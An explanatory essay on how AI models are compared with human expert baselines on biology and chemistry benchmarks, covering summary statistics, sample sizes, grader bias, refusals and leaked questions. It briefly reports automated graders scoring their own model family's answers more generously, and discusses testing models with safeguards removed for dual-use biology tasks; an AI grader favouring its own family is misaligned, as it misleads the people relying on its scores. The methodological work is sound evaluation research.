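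Small differences in instructions can also distort comparisons between people and models. In one long virology task in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the instructions for human participants left out a required section that accounted for three of the ten marking criteria. The researchers scored people on the other seven criteria and the models on all ten. They point out that a strict comparison would require regrading the models or collecting new data.

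People and models should also answer the same questions. *Biomni*, which describes an AI agent for biomedical research, reports that the agent scored 74.4% on LAB-Bench's database questions, compared with 74.7% for humans. To save money, the agent answered a sample of only about an eighth of the benchmark. If the human figure comes from the full set, a slightly easier or harder sample could easily account for the 0.3-point difference. Human scores also stop applying when a benchmark changes. *K-Bench* (2026) notes that LABBench2, the 2026 revision of LAB-Bench, uses free-response tasks in more realistic settings, so a human score of 79% on the earlier multiple-choice questions doesn't show how experts would do on it.

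### OpenAI's biology baselines

OpenAI has published human scores for several biology tests that together illustrate most of these choices. The main descriptions are in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models that anyone can download, and in the accompanying study by Wallace and colleagues.

TroubleshootingBench is the most carefully built of the tests. OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs to write down procedures that they had used and that were not available online. Procedures adapted from publications had to differ in at least several steps. The scientists wrote three questions for each procedure. Each question describes a mistake in carrying out the procedure and the failed result, and the person or model has to work out what went wrong. Wallace and colleagues report that scientists submitted more than 100 protocols, of which 52 passed a quality check,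 making 156 questions. Twelve other PhD scientists, each with at least a year of laboratory experience, provided the baseline. The 80th percentile of their scores was 36.4%, which OpenAI uses as its indicator threshold.

The 12 experts answered only one question per protocol, or 52 of the 156 questions, and Wallace and colleagues tested models on the same 52. Using the same questions keeps the comparison fair, and the smaller set saves the experts two-thirds of the work but makes the results less precise. A score of 40% has a standard error of nearly seven percentage points on 52 questions, compared with about four on all 156.

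For ProtocolQA Open-Ended, the short-answer version of ProtocolQA, OpenAI recruited 19 PhD scientists with more than a year of laboratory experience. Their median score was 42%. OpenAI also quotes a higher figure of 54%, but its documents describe it inconsistently. The model card calls it a consensus baseline, while Wallace and colleagues call it the 80th percentile. The 80th percentile is more plausible, because a consensus normally means the most common answer, and free-text answers have no fixed options to count. If 54% is the 80th percentile, a model that scores 50% is just below one strong scientist, whereas if it is a consensus, the model is close to the combined judgement of all 19.

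The tacit-knowledge set consists of multiple-choice questions that OpenAI made with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. They cover practical knowledge that people usually pick up only by doing the work or talking to someone who has. The model card gives the experts' 80th percentile score as 63% and their consensus score, which uses their most common answer to each question, as 80%. OpenAI's earlier system card for o1 gives the same consensus score and a median of 57% for what appears to be the same set.

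| Test | Format | Human reference scores |
|---|---|---|
| TroubleshootingBench | Short answer | 80th percentile 36.4% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Short answer | Median 42%; a higher score of 54%, labelled in two ways |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple choice | Median 57%; 80th percentile 63%; consensus 80% |
| Virology troubleshooting | Multiple choice | Average 40% |
| Long-form biological risk questions | Long written answers | About 20% |

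The descriptions of these baselines give the experts' qualifications in some detail, but not their pay, their time limit or whether they could search the web. A reader therefore can't tell whether 36.4% is what a good scientist scores when rushed or close to the best such people can do.

### How the summary score moves the bar

An evaluator who tests 12 experts has to turn their scores into one number, and much depends on the method. In an invented example, the experts take a 50-question multiple-choice test with four options per question and score 18, 22, 26, 28, 30, 32, 34, 36, 40, 44, 52 and 70%.

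The mean of the 12 scores is 36%, and the median, halfway between the sixth and seventh scores, is 33%. The 80th percentile, which about four-fifths of the group fall below, is near the tenth score. Its exact value depends on the formula. One standard spreadsheet function gives 43% and another gives 47%.

To find the majority answer, the evaluator takes the option that the most experts chose for each question and marks those choices as one person's answers. The 12 experts' total scores aren't enough to work this out, so suppose that eight experts were right on 12 of the questions, five on another 16, two on another 20, and none on the last two. The vote is right on the first 12, and also on the next 16 if the seven experts who were wrong split about evenly among the three wrong options. That makes 28 correct answers out of 50, or 56%, although only two of the 12 experts scored above 50%.

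Voting helps because the experts make different mistakes. If the seven had all chosen the same wrong option when they erred, the vote would have been right on only 12 questions (24%), which is worse than the average expert.

The "best attempt" can mean the best expert's score, which was 70%, or the share of questions that at least one of the 12 experts answered correctly, which was 96%. OpenAI uses something similar to the second measure on some cybersecurity tests, counting a problem as solved if the model succeeds in any of 12 attempts. The gap between 36% and 96% shows why McCaslin and colleagues ask for the same metrics for people and models wherever possible.

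| Summary | Score | Question it answers about a model |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 33% | Does it outscore half of these experts? |
| Mean | 36% | Does it beat the average of their scores? |
| 80th percentile | 43% | Does it outscore about four in five of them? |
| Majority answer | 56% | Does it beat a vote of the whole group? |
| Best expert | 70% | Does it beat everyone who took the test? |
| Any expert correct | 96% | Does it solve more than all of them could between them? |

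A model that scored 50% on this test would do better than most individual experts but worse than a vote among them, and a developer could truthfully report either comparison.

The summaries also differ in how much they depend on one person. If an expert who scored 44% had taken the place of the one who scored 70%, the mean would have fallen by two points and the best score by 18, but the median and the 80th percentile would not have changed.

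### The typical expert, the best expert or a team

Evaluators disagree about which human result a model should have to beat. OpenAI uses the 80th percentile on TroubleshootingBench and has reported medians and consensus scores elsewhere, while FrontierScience suggests a consensus among specialists.

The case for using the typical expert as the baseline is strongest when the worry is that a model will help a novice do harm. Such a novice is unlikely to get advice from even one ordinary specialist, let alone a panel, so a model that matches the median specialist already offers help the novice lacked. A higher bar is therefore more lenient on the developer. On the tacit-knowledge set in August 2025, every model OpenAI tested scored above the 80th percentile of individual experts, but none reached the expert consensus. Judged by the consensus alone, all of them would have seemed to fall short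 of experts.

The median expert score can be low because some baseliners are tired or working outside their speciality, and beating those people proves little. The 80th percentile is a reasonable compromise, since the weakest performers have little effect on it and it doesn't depend on a single top scorer. With only 12 experts, though, it depends on two or three people near the top.

The best expert is the right reference for claims that a model exceeds human ability or could advance the work of a leading laboratory. But the top score tends to rise with the number of people tested. A model may beat the best of 12 experts and lose to the best of 100, so such claims mean little without the size of the group. The top scorer was probably also a little lucky and might do worse on a second test.

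A team is the natural comparison for organisations that already have one. A drug company or a government laboratory wants to know whether a model adds anything to what its staff can work out together, not how it compares with a lone postdoc. Taking the majority answer from several experts is an easy substitute for testing a team, but a proper team baseline would let the experts argue, divide up the work and check each other's results, as real colleagues do.

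Wallace and colleagues ran the model repeatedly on the tacit-knowledge questions and took its most common answer to each, which may make the comparison between one model and 19 people fairer. The model's score did not improve, whereas the experts' most common answers scored 23 points above the experts' median score. This is probably because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes, while scientists from different laboratories make different ones.

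The choice of reference therefore depends on which mistake would be worse. A developer that sets a safety threshold too low may add unnecessary safeguards, but one that sets it too high may release a dangerous model without them. That favours using the typical expert for safety decisions. Anyone who claims that a model has overtaken the best scientists should have to meet the higher standard. If developers published each expert's answers, or at least each expert's score where the questions are sensitive, readers wouldn't have to rely on the developer's choice. Scores are enough to calculate the mean, the median and any percentile, but working out the experts' vote requires their answers.

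## When does a higher score show that a model outperforms experts?

Any summary of the experts' scores comes from a handful of people who answered a limited number of questions. A model that scores higher may be better than experts of that kind. But the evaluator may also have recruited a weak panel or chosen questions that happened to suit the model, or the model may have had a lucky run. To show that the model outperforms experts, its lead has to be larger than chance could easily produce. The comparison also has to be fair, because more data won't correct for a biased grader or a tool that only one side had.

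### How large the lead has to be

If the model's score and the experts' scores are independent, their standard errors (SE) combine like this:

SE(difference) = √(SE(model)² + SE(experts)²)

The experts' standard error is s/√n, where n is the number of experts and s is the standard deviation of their scores, roughly how far a typical expert is from the average. The model's standard error is calculated the same way, using runs instead of people. By convention, a lead is statistically significant if it is more than about twice the standard error of the difference. If there were no real difference, a gap that large in either direction would occur about 5% of the time.

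Running a model again is cheap, but it can't make up for a small panel of experts. Suppose the experts' standard error is 12 points and the model's is 2 points after ten runs. The combined error is then 12.2 points. A thousand runs would cut the model's error to 0.2 points but the combined error only to 12.0, because extra runs don't reduce the uncertainty about how other experts would have scored. Keeping ten runs but using four times as many experts would cut the combined error to about 6.3 points.

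Running the model more times on the same questions removes only part of the uncertainty, even in the model's own score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger pool. In one of his examples, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across the questions. Taking two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and taking six cuts it by five-ninths. No number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

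If the model and the experts answer the same questions, the evaluator can compare them question by question. Some of the luck in the choice of questions then cancels out, because a hard question tends to lower both scores. Miller calculates that a correlation of 0.5 between two models' scores reduces the variance of the difference by a third. The same method works for comparing a model with the experts' average, provided the evaluator keeps the experts' answers to each question. The reduction may be smaller, though, because people and models often struggle with different questions.

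Even with this reduction, Miller estimates that a test needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a real three-point gap. With the 52 TroubleshootingBench questions that OpenAI's experts answered, the smallest gap detectable under the same assumptions is 13 points. Uncertainty is greater when questions are related. On one reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error.

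These formulas also assume enough data for averages to follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that the usual error bars are too small, often far too small, on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They recommend Bayesian and other alternatives. In the extreme case, a model passes a task ten times out of ten and the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, although a model that fails a quarter of the time would also pass all ten in about one of every 18 sets of ten attempts.

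Experts often answer only some of the questions, so their average scores depend on both their skill and the difficulty of the questions they received. SecureBio reports, in its account of testing GPT-5.5 before release, that it often assigns experts a subset, and that on one test the only expert whom the model didn't outscore had answered just two questions. A mixed-effects model can separate skill from difficulty by estimating one adjustment for each person and another for each question. *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026) used this method to compare people who answered overlapping sets of questions using AI assistants of different sizes. It would suit expert baselines equally well, though an expert with two answers would still add very little information.

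### The expert scores in ABC-Bench

Liu and colleagues published enough detail about ABC-Bench for readers to check such a comparison themselves. The benchmark, from SecureBio, tests models as agents that can use software tools and work through a problem in many steps. One task is to design DNA fragments that join into a longer sequence. Another is a dual-use design task concerning the safety screening of DNA orders. The third is to program a laboratory robot to carry out a routine procedure. Software checks the answers and awards partial credit.

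The baseliners needed a PhD in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent industry experience. They also needed at least a year of practical molecular biology and two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours per task and could use the internet but not AI. Each of the eight models attempted each task ten times.

| Task | Experts | Expert mean | Range of model means | Experts needed to detect a gap of 0.10 |
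|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment design | 12 | 0.33 ± 0.12 | 0.70 to 1.00 | about 136 |
| Dual-use design | 13 | 0.22 ± 0.07 | 0.39 to 0.78 (four models) | about 50 |
| Laboratory robot | 9 | 0.20 ± 0.09 | 0.51 to 1.00 | about 58 |

Liu and colleagues label the ± figures as standard errors. If they were standard deviations, the standard error for the nine experts on the robot task would be only 0.03, and the comparison would look three times as precise.

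The published percentiles support that label and show how unevenly the experts performed. On fragment design, a model that scored 0.75 was at the 58th percentile of the experts, while one that scored 0.76 was at the 92nd, so four of the 12 experts must have scored about 0.75. A perfect score was also only at the 92nd percentile, so one expert must have matched it. Those five experts account for almost all the points in the expert average, so the other seven scored zero or very close to it. Scores distributed this way have a standard error of 0.12, which matches the published figure.

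Liu and colleagues correctly report that every model outperformed the median expert on all three tasks, but on fragment design the median expert scored about zero. The five experts who made progress on that task averaged 0.80, higher than four of the eight models scored. Reporting that five of 12 experts largely succeeded may be more informative than comparing models with the median. With so few people, the share of all such biologists who would succeed could be anywhere from about 15% to 72%.

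On the robot task, the experts' 95% interval is about 0.02 to 0.38 by the usual formula. Allowing for the small sample gives a wider interval, 0 to 0.41. All eight models scored above that range, but their scores are also uncertain, so the test has to be on the difference between a model's score and the experts' score.

| Model | Score on the robot task | Lead over the experts | 95% interval for the lead |
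|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.51 ± 0.14 | 0.31 | −0.04 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.57 ± 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.03 to 0.71 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.73 ± 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.21 to 0.85 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.73 ± 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.23 to 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.90 ± 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.49 to 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.93 ± 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.51 to 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.59 to 1.00 |

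Claude Sonnet 4's lead over the experts could be due to chance, since its interval includes zero. The other seven models did better than the experts, although the evidence for Qwen3.5 is weak. Testing eight models makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a guide to reporting evaluations, asks evaluators to explain how they handled multiple comparisons. A simple correction is to divide the 5% significance threshold by eight. Qwen3.5's lead is then no longer significant, but the leads of the other six models still are. All eight comparisons also use the same nine experts, so an unusually weak panel would have made every model look better.

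For smaller gaps, nine experts are far too few. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ at the usual 5% level, an evaluator needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ²

The standard deviation on the robot task is 0.09 × √9 = 0.27, so reliably detecting a difference of 0.10 requires 7.85 × 0.27² / 0.10², or about 58 experts. This assumes that the evaluator has run the model often enough to know its average almost exactly. Liu and colleagues had nine experts, so they could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.25 or more. The figure of 58 is rough because nine people are too few to estimate precisely how much experts vary, and the true requirement could be below 30 or above 200.

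AISI recommends using such calculations to choose the number of baseliners. A model that leads by 0.80 would pass with either nine or 58 experts. The calculations matter most when a model is close to expert level, which is also when a developer has to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold.

### Biology or programming?

A statistically significant difference shows that these experts did worse on these tasks, but it doesn't show why. Liu and colleagues found errors in biological reasoning, such as ruling out suitable options too early, and programming errors, where the code didn't do what its author intended. They corrected simple syntax errors before scoring and left out two incomplete submissions. Several submissions still had coding mistakes, despite the two-year Python requirement.

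Liu and colleagues point out that a biologist designing DNA fragments would more naturally use a dedicated design tool or work by hand than write a program, and they accept that the coding format may have held the experts back. The scores are a fair baseline for biologists who have to solve the problem in code, but they probably understate how well the same people design DNA. Programs that failed outright would explain the seven near-zero scores on fragment design at least as well as poor biology would.

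The conditions also differed in ways that are easy to miss:

- On fragment design, the experts handed in a program that would generate the fragments, while the models handed in the finished fragments and could check them first.
- On the robot task, the models had a simulator and instructions to test their program in it and fix any errors. The experts' instructions didn't mention one.
- Liu and colleagues revised the models' instructions several times to get the best performance out of them. The experts worked from an early version, though it contained more hints about the biology and the method.

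The hints favoured the experts and the other differences favoured the models, but the scores don't show how far these effects cancel out. A small laboratory trial suggests that being able to test and correct a program helps a lot. An older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, wrote programs for a real robot while a person passed back the exact error messages. The model usually fixed each error at the first attempt, and all three experiments worked, a better result than in the simulated version of the task. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model didn't always check its work in the simulation.

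They recommend letting experts use their normal tools and workflows in future. They also think feedback after the first task would have led some people to spend more time checking and less on background research. Evaluators could also score the biological plan separately from the code. If the experts' plans were as good as the models' but their programs failed, the benchmark would have shown that the models are better programmers.

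### Graders that treat people and models differently

Another risk with free-text answers is that the autograder may be stricter with people than with models. AISI checks how often its autograders agree with an expert grader and whether they are biased for or against answers from people or particular models. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and typically finds values of 0.75 to 0.90 on its finished question sets.

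A reliable autograder can still show a model ahead of experts when the two are equally accurate. Suppose experts and a model each write 100 answers, and half of each group's answers are correct. The autograder fails five of the experts' correct answers because they are terse, and passes five of the model's wrong answers because they are fluent. The experts then score 45% and the model 55%, even though the autograder has marked 95% of all the answers correctly and its alpha is 0.90, at the top of AISI's usual range.

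AISI's routine check of about 50 answers from a new model would probably find only two or three such errors, too few to distinguish bias from ordinary mistakes. To rule out a bias of this size, evaluators would need a larger sample of both human and model answers, marked by experts who don't know who wrote them. They could then compare how often the autograder scores each group too high and too low. AISI tells the autograder that a scientist wrote every answer, which hides the source but not the writing style.

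AISI found no sign that its autograders favoured their own answers, but McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which automated graders recognised answers from their own model family and scored them more generously. They ask developers to name the grading model, describe its instructions, and report how well it agreed with human graders or another autograder. ABC-Bench avoids the problem because software checks its answers against fixed criteria, but few free-text questions can be marked that way.

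### Refusals and blank answers

Models sometimes refuse to answer questions about dangerous biology, and the evaluator has to decide how to score those refusals. Liu and colleagues excluded them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored a perfect 1.00 on fragment design, but it refused 58% of the attempts. Counting those refusals as failures would lower its score to about 0.42, which is not clearly above the experts' 0.33. The same calculation would lower Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 0.70 to 0.35 and Claude Opus 4 from 0.71 to 0.34.

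A refusal is a failure for someone who wants help from the released model, but it is missing data for a safety evaluator who wants to know what the model could do if a user got past its safeguards. Even for the evaluator, the perfect score may overstate the model's ability, because the attempts it refused may have been harder than those it completed.

SecureBio reported GPT-5.5's results on ABC-Bench both with refusals scored as zeros and with refusals excluded. Reporting both scores doesn't fully solve the problem of refusals, because the model often submitted a partly correct answer while saying that it wouldn't help. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing a version of the model without safeguards alongside the normal one, though they note that removing safeguards can occasionally lower a score.

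People leave questions blank too. AISI marks "no answer" separately, whether it reflects an ethical refusal or admitted ignorance, and calculates scores both over all questions and over attempted questions only. Counting only attempted questions would favor anyone who skips what they don't know. Evaluators therefore need to record why an answer is missing and apply the same rule to experts and models.

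### Leaked, wrong and hand-picked questions

A model's training data may include a benchmark's questions and answers. This raises the model's score but not the experts', and the effect grows as the benchmark ages. Liu and colleagues withheld the instructions for ABC-Bench's dual-use task but published those for two other tasks, so later models may have been trained on those two. Evaluators can guard against this by keeping some questions private or by writing new ones of similar difficulty. If the model's lead over the experts shrinks on the new questions, part of the original lead probably came from memorization.

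Errors in the answer key lower the score of anyone who knows the right answer, but raise the score of a model that has memorised the key or learned the same misconception as the question's author. If a tenth of the answers in the key were wrong, a perfectly informed expert would score 90%, and a model that scored 97% would be reproducing mistakes. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to describe how evaluators checked the answer key. In their example of good practice, two independent experts review every question, and the evaluators discard any question on which the experts disagree. An overly rigid key can also penalise correct answers, for instance when a grader rejects one given in different units.

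When question writers drop the questions that current models answer correctly, as OpenAI did for FrontierScience, they bias the comparison against those models. Suppose a model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across questions, as in Miller's example, so that it averages 50%. If the writers keep only the questions it fails at the first attempt, it will average 33% when it tries them again. Experts who also average 50%, and whose strengths are unrelated to the model's, would still score 50%, so the selection alone would give them a 17-point lead. If the experts find the same questions hard, their score also falls and the false lead is smaller.

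The opposite bias occurs when writers keep only the questions that experts got right, as in the Diamond subset of GPQA. The best remedy for both biases is to test people and models on a random sample of the unfiltered questions. If that is too expensive, evaluators can at least recruit new experts and exclude the models used to filter the questions.

### What STREAM asks developers to report

Readers can judge these problems only if developers describe how they made the comparison. STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria for chemical and biological benchmarks, five of which concern the baseline. Each criterion has a minimum for partial credit and further details for full credit.

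| | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Human baseline: participants | Number, field and qualifications | How the evaluators recruited them, and any likely sampling bias |
| Human baseline: results | Summary scores | Uncertainty, reasons for the choice of summary, and differences between the human and AI tests |
| Human baseline: conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives, time actually spent, and any problems during testing |
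| No human baseline: reason | A brief justification | Supporting details, such as a rough cost |
| No human baseline: substitute | Another way to interpret the score | Why the substitute is valid, and its main uncertainties |

All of this has to appear in the model report itself, even if another organisation collected the baseline and published it elsewhere. McCaslin and colleagues expect that most valid reports without a baseline will lack one because it isn't feasible, owing to cost, law or safety, or because it wouldn't be informative. A baseline may be uninformative if the task is trivial for people or if weaker models have already far outscored experts. Showing that weaker models outscored experts still requires an earlier expert score, so any flaw in that score also weakens the case for omitting a new baseline.

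*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared how three reports from spring 2025 presented results on SecureBio's virology test. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave confidence intervals for the model but no human scores, while OpenAI's report on o3 and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Readers couldn't have calculated the standard error of the difference between the model and human scores from any of the three.

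McCaslin and colleagues make clear that STREAM rates how well an evaluation is reported, not how good the evaluation is. Their example of a well-reported result uses a hypothetical panel of 15 experts who average 62%, with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. That implies a standard error of about five points, so even if a model's score were known exactly, the panel could reliably detect only gaps of about 14 points or more. A developer could therefore earn full credit under STREAM with a panel too small to reliably detect a ten-point lead.

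## How do current models compare with experts on scientific tasks?

The best models now outscore PhD-level experts on written questions about biology and troubleshooting experiments, by margins too large to be explained by the small number of experts tested. In chemistry, they score about the same as a typical chemist but well below a group of chemists who vote on answers. On research judgement, the best model has narrowly beaten a strong human baseline, but in machine learning rather than laboratory science. On adapting a published protocol, a routine laboratory task, the best model scores 59%, and nobody has measured how a scientist would score.

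Much of the evidence on biology comes from AISI's trends report of December 2025. It covers unnamed models released between 2022 and October 2025, so it shows how well the best model performed at each point in that period, but not how any particular model performs. Newer models have probably moved further ahead.

### Knowledge of biology and chemistry

AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. The questions cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge of the field. PhD holders and equivalent professionals scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry.

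AISI reports the models' scores relative to these baselines. Models scored about 40% below the biology experts in 2022 and first passed them at the beginning of 2024. By 2025, the best scored 60% above them. The experts scored 38%, so the models' absolute scores rose from about 23% (38% × 0.6) to about 61% (38% × 1.6). For chemistry, AISI says only that models were catching up quickly.

The model's 23-point lead in biology is unlikely to be due to chance. With 280 questions, the model's standard error is at most three points. AISI's report doesn't give the number of experts who took the test, but even if the experts' standard error were six points, the lead would be more than three times the combined error.

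However, the result depends on the baseline score. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, a shorter summary for general readers, says that biology PhD holders average 40 to 50% on the biology set, but the chart beside it uses 38%. Applying "60% higher" to 50% would give the best model a score of 80%, not 61%.

In 2025, Adrian Mirza and colleagues published ChemBench, a chemistry test with more than 2,600 questions. The group's leader recalls in *Behind the ChemBench Paper* that the team asked colleagues in its chemistry department to take the test as a human baseline. The team first built a website that drew the molecules, because the questions stored them as text codes that most chemists can't read easily. Many of the models outscored the chemistry PhD students who took part.

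These students were still in training, and recruiting from one department risks the sampling bias that McCaslin and colleagues want developers to disclose. The test may also reward recall more than reasoning. Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025), in *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, note that o1, a reasoning model from late 2024, scored 64% on ChemBench, only three points more than GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model from May 2024.

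SUPERChem, a newer test, seems to contradict ChemBench, on which older models beat PhD students. Its 500 questions come from unpublished examinations and the scientific literature, and Peking University tested 174 undergraduates for the human baseline. Second-year chemistry majors scored 40.3% without books, while GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 38.5%. Peking University concluded that models had not yet surpassed trained human expertise.

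The questions might explain this, though the two groups' qualifications can't. SUPERChem draws partly on examination questions, and second-year students have recently practised for examinations. The gap is also less than two points, and the model's standard error on 500 questions is just over two, so the result is effectively a tie. The result is probably also out of date. Wizwand's *Chemistry Reasoning on SUPERChem text only* lists scores from March 2026 of 63.2% for Gemini 3 Pro and 58% for GPT-5.2, but these are for a version without images, which may be easier, so they can't be compared directly with the students' 40.3%.

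*ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative chemistry baseline. Each question shows a drawing of a molecule or reaction, describes an observed effect, and offers four explanations, each based on a different feature of the drawing. The correct explanation comes from a published paper. Eight chemists (five faculty members and three PhD-level or postdoctoral researchers) answered 600 of the 1,180 questions without seeing the papers.

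| Who answered the 600 questions | Score |
|---|---|
| Weakest of the eight chemists | 68.3% |
| Average of the eight | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (early 2026) | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (early 2026) | 76.7% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 77.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (early 2026) | 78.5% |
| Best of the eight chemists | 80.0% |
| Majority vote of the eight | at least 94% |

The last figure follows from a check of the answer key, in which at least five of the eight chemists chose the correct answer on 94.0% of the questions. All four models therefore scored higher than the average chemist, lower than the best one, and at least 15 points lower than a majority vote of the eight.

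One of the chemists scored 94.1% on questions from his own area of chemistry. This is only one person, and the models may also score higher on those questions, but it suggests that many of the chemists' errors came from answering questions outside their own areas. A laboratory that can ask the right specialist may therefore lose accuracy by asking a model instead.

Chen and colleagues describe the human scores as a guide to difficulty, not a direct comparison with models. That caution seems right, because the models' leads over the panel are only one to five points, while the panel's own scores span almost 12. People and models differ more clearly in their errors. In 100 of its 140 wrong answers, GPT-5.4 recognised the relevant features but chose the wrong one as the main cause. A chemist who attempted those 100 questions without the source papers got 60 right. People and models with similar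 totals evidently failed on different questions, so a chemist and a model might do better together than either would alone.

*ChemInsight* (2026) reports weaker model performance in chemistry. Its benchmark has 203 difficult questions in 50 bundles, and scores both the share of correct answers and how far a model gets through each chain of linked steps. Models, including eight recent reasoning models, did poorly on both measures. But these results don't show that models are worse than chemists, because the questions were chosen for difficulty.

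### Troubleshooting experiments

Some questions in each AISI set describe a common problem in an experiment and ask for advice. PhD-level experts scored 44% on these questions in biology and 38% in chemistry. A model first outscored the experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model AISI tested did. The most advanced models scored almost 90% higher, in relative terms, than the experts' 44% in biology.

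AISI's executive summary says that models are "up to 90% better than human experts", but omits the experts' score of 44%. With that base, 90% better means a score of about 84% (44% × 1.9), or a lead of 40 percentage points. Without it, a reader could easily think that a model solves 90% of problems or scores 90 points more than an expert. The same phrase would also describe a model that scored 7.6% on a test where experts scored 4%, although both scores would be too low for either to be much use in a laboratory.

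A model's relative lead also depends on how high the experts scored. If experts score 44%, a perfect score is 127% higher than theirs, but if they score 64%, it is only 56% higher. A 60% lead on one AISI test and a 90% lead on another therefore don't show that models are stronger on the second.

| AISI test | Expert score | Best models, relative to experts | Best models, absolute | Largest possible relative lead |
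|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | 60% higher | about 61% | 163% |
| Chemistry questions | 48% | Size not stated | – | 108% |
| Biology troubleshooting | 44% | Almost 90% higher | about 84% | 127% |
| Chemistry troubleshooting | 38% | Size not stated | – | 163% |
| Image tasks | 42%, 48% and 64% | Higher since mid-2025 | – | 138%, 108% and 56% |

The biology experts lost 56 marks in every 100 and the best models lost about 16, so the models lost about 71% fewer. The gap in percentage points is the safest summary, because a reader can calculate the other figures from it and the expert score.

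Part of the models' 40-point lead may reflect how they write. A rubric that gives credit for each relevant point favours an answer that lists six possible causes and a check for each over one that names only the most likely cause. A model can write the longer answer in seconds, while a person paid per answer has little reason to. Yet a scientist with one sample left may prefer the single best guess. Evaluators could test for this effect of writing style by limiting models and experts to the same number of words, or by asking for one cause and one next step.

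Other comparisons had similar results. All eight models tested on ABC-Bench beat the median expert, and GPT-5.5 outscored all but one of the experts on another SecureBio test. Different organisations wrote the tests and recruited the experts, so a single weak panel can't explain all of the results.

### Reading laboratory images

A written question describes the problem in words, which beginners often can't do because they don't know which details matter. AISI therefore wrote questions that pair a photograph with a request a novice might make, for example about colonies in a petri dish, possible contamination or the reading on an instrument. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on the three groups of these questions. AISI ran each model 20 times on every task.

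For most of AISI's testing period, models gave much worse advice than a PhD student in a relevant laboratory would have. Their advice first surpassed the experts' in mid-2025, about a year after models had outperformed experts on written troubleshooting questions and more than a year after they had on biology questions. AISI doesn't state the size of the lead, but it can't be more than 36 points on the group where experts scored 64%.

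The baseline shows how well experts read a photograph that someone else has taken, which is not how they usually work. At the bench, they could tilt the dish, look at the control sample or ask what happened the day before. Losing these options probably lowers an expert's performance more than a model's, since the model never had them. The comparison is fair for remote advice, where both would see only the picture, but it probably overstates how well a model compares with an expert in the room.

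### Writing and adapting protocols

AISI asks models to write complete protocols for three long tasks and has two grading models score them on a ten-point scale. A score below five means the protocol lacks at least one essential component and wouldn't work. Models first wrote protocols that scored above this threshold in late 2024, and laboratory staff have since confirmed that selected protocols are feasible.

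The line at five separates feasible from infeasible protocols, not experts from novices. AISI says that models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing protocols, but unlike for its other tests, it doesn't give the experts' scores. Its published evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that models can write feasible protocols than for the claim that they write better ones than experts.

Scientists more often adapt an existing protocol than write one from scratch, for instance because they have a different cell type or lack a particular instrument. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built a test from such changes. They work at Benchling, whose software many biologists use to record experiments, and they compared published protocols with the versions that scientists had modified on Benchling for real work. They turned the differences into 149 tasks from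 96 protocols, and based each task's rubric on what the scientist had changed and which later steps the change affected.

Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 59.2%, with a 95% interval from 56.8% to 61.5%. The other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. Counting only the best of ten attempts at each task, Opus 5 would still have missed about a quarter of the marks. Models are a long way from the maximum, but Sivakumar and colleagues did not measure a human baseline. At least two scientists with PhDs reviewed every task, but only to judge whether the question and rubric were sound.

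As on FrontierScience, a good scientist could lose marks for an answer that differs from the rubric but works equally well. Sivakumar and colleagues found that models did worst on tasks that require judging which approach an expert would consider most likely or best. Experts are also most likely to disagree with each other on these tasks.

The test also differs from ordinary laboratory work in that its tasks are harder than most everyday adjustments and a model has to answer at once, without asking which reagents are available. One of the nine models, GPT-5.6 Terra, graded all the answers. A second grader gave similar scores in a smaller check, so the choice of grader probably matters less than the missing human baseline. Fifteen scientists who hadn't seen the rubrics could cover the whole test by attempting ten tasks each. That would give only one human answer per task, but it would be enough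 to show whether scientists are far ahead of Opus 5 or well behind it.

### Research judgement

All the tests so far give a person or a model a question that someone else chose. A working scientist also has to decide which problem to study, which experiment to run next and what to conclude from the result. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured the last two skills, which they call experimental research taste. The experiments are in machine learning, so they run on a computer and usually take minutes or hours.

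The eight tasks are secret, but an unused one has been published. In it, a person or model gets about five billion tokens (word fragments) of unfiltered web text in nine languages and has to choose the 500 million that will train the best small language model. They can try a selection, look at the score and try another.

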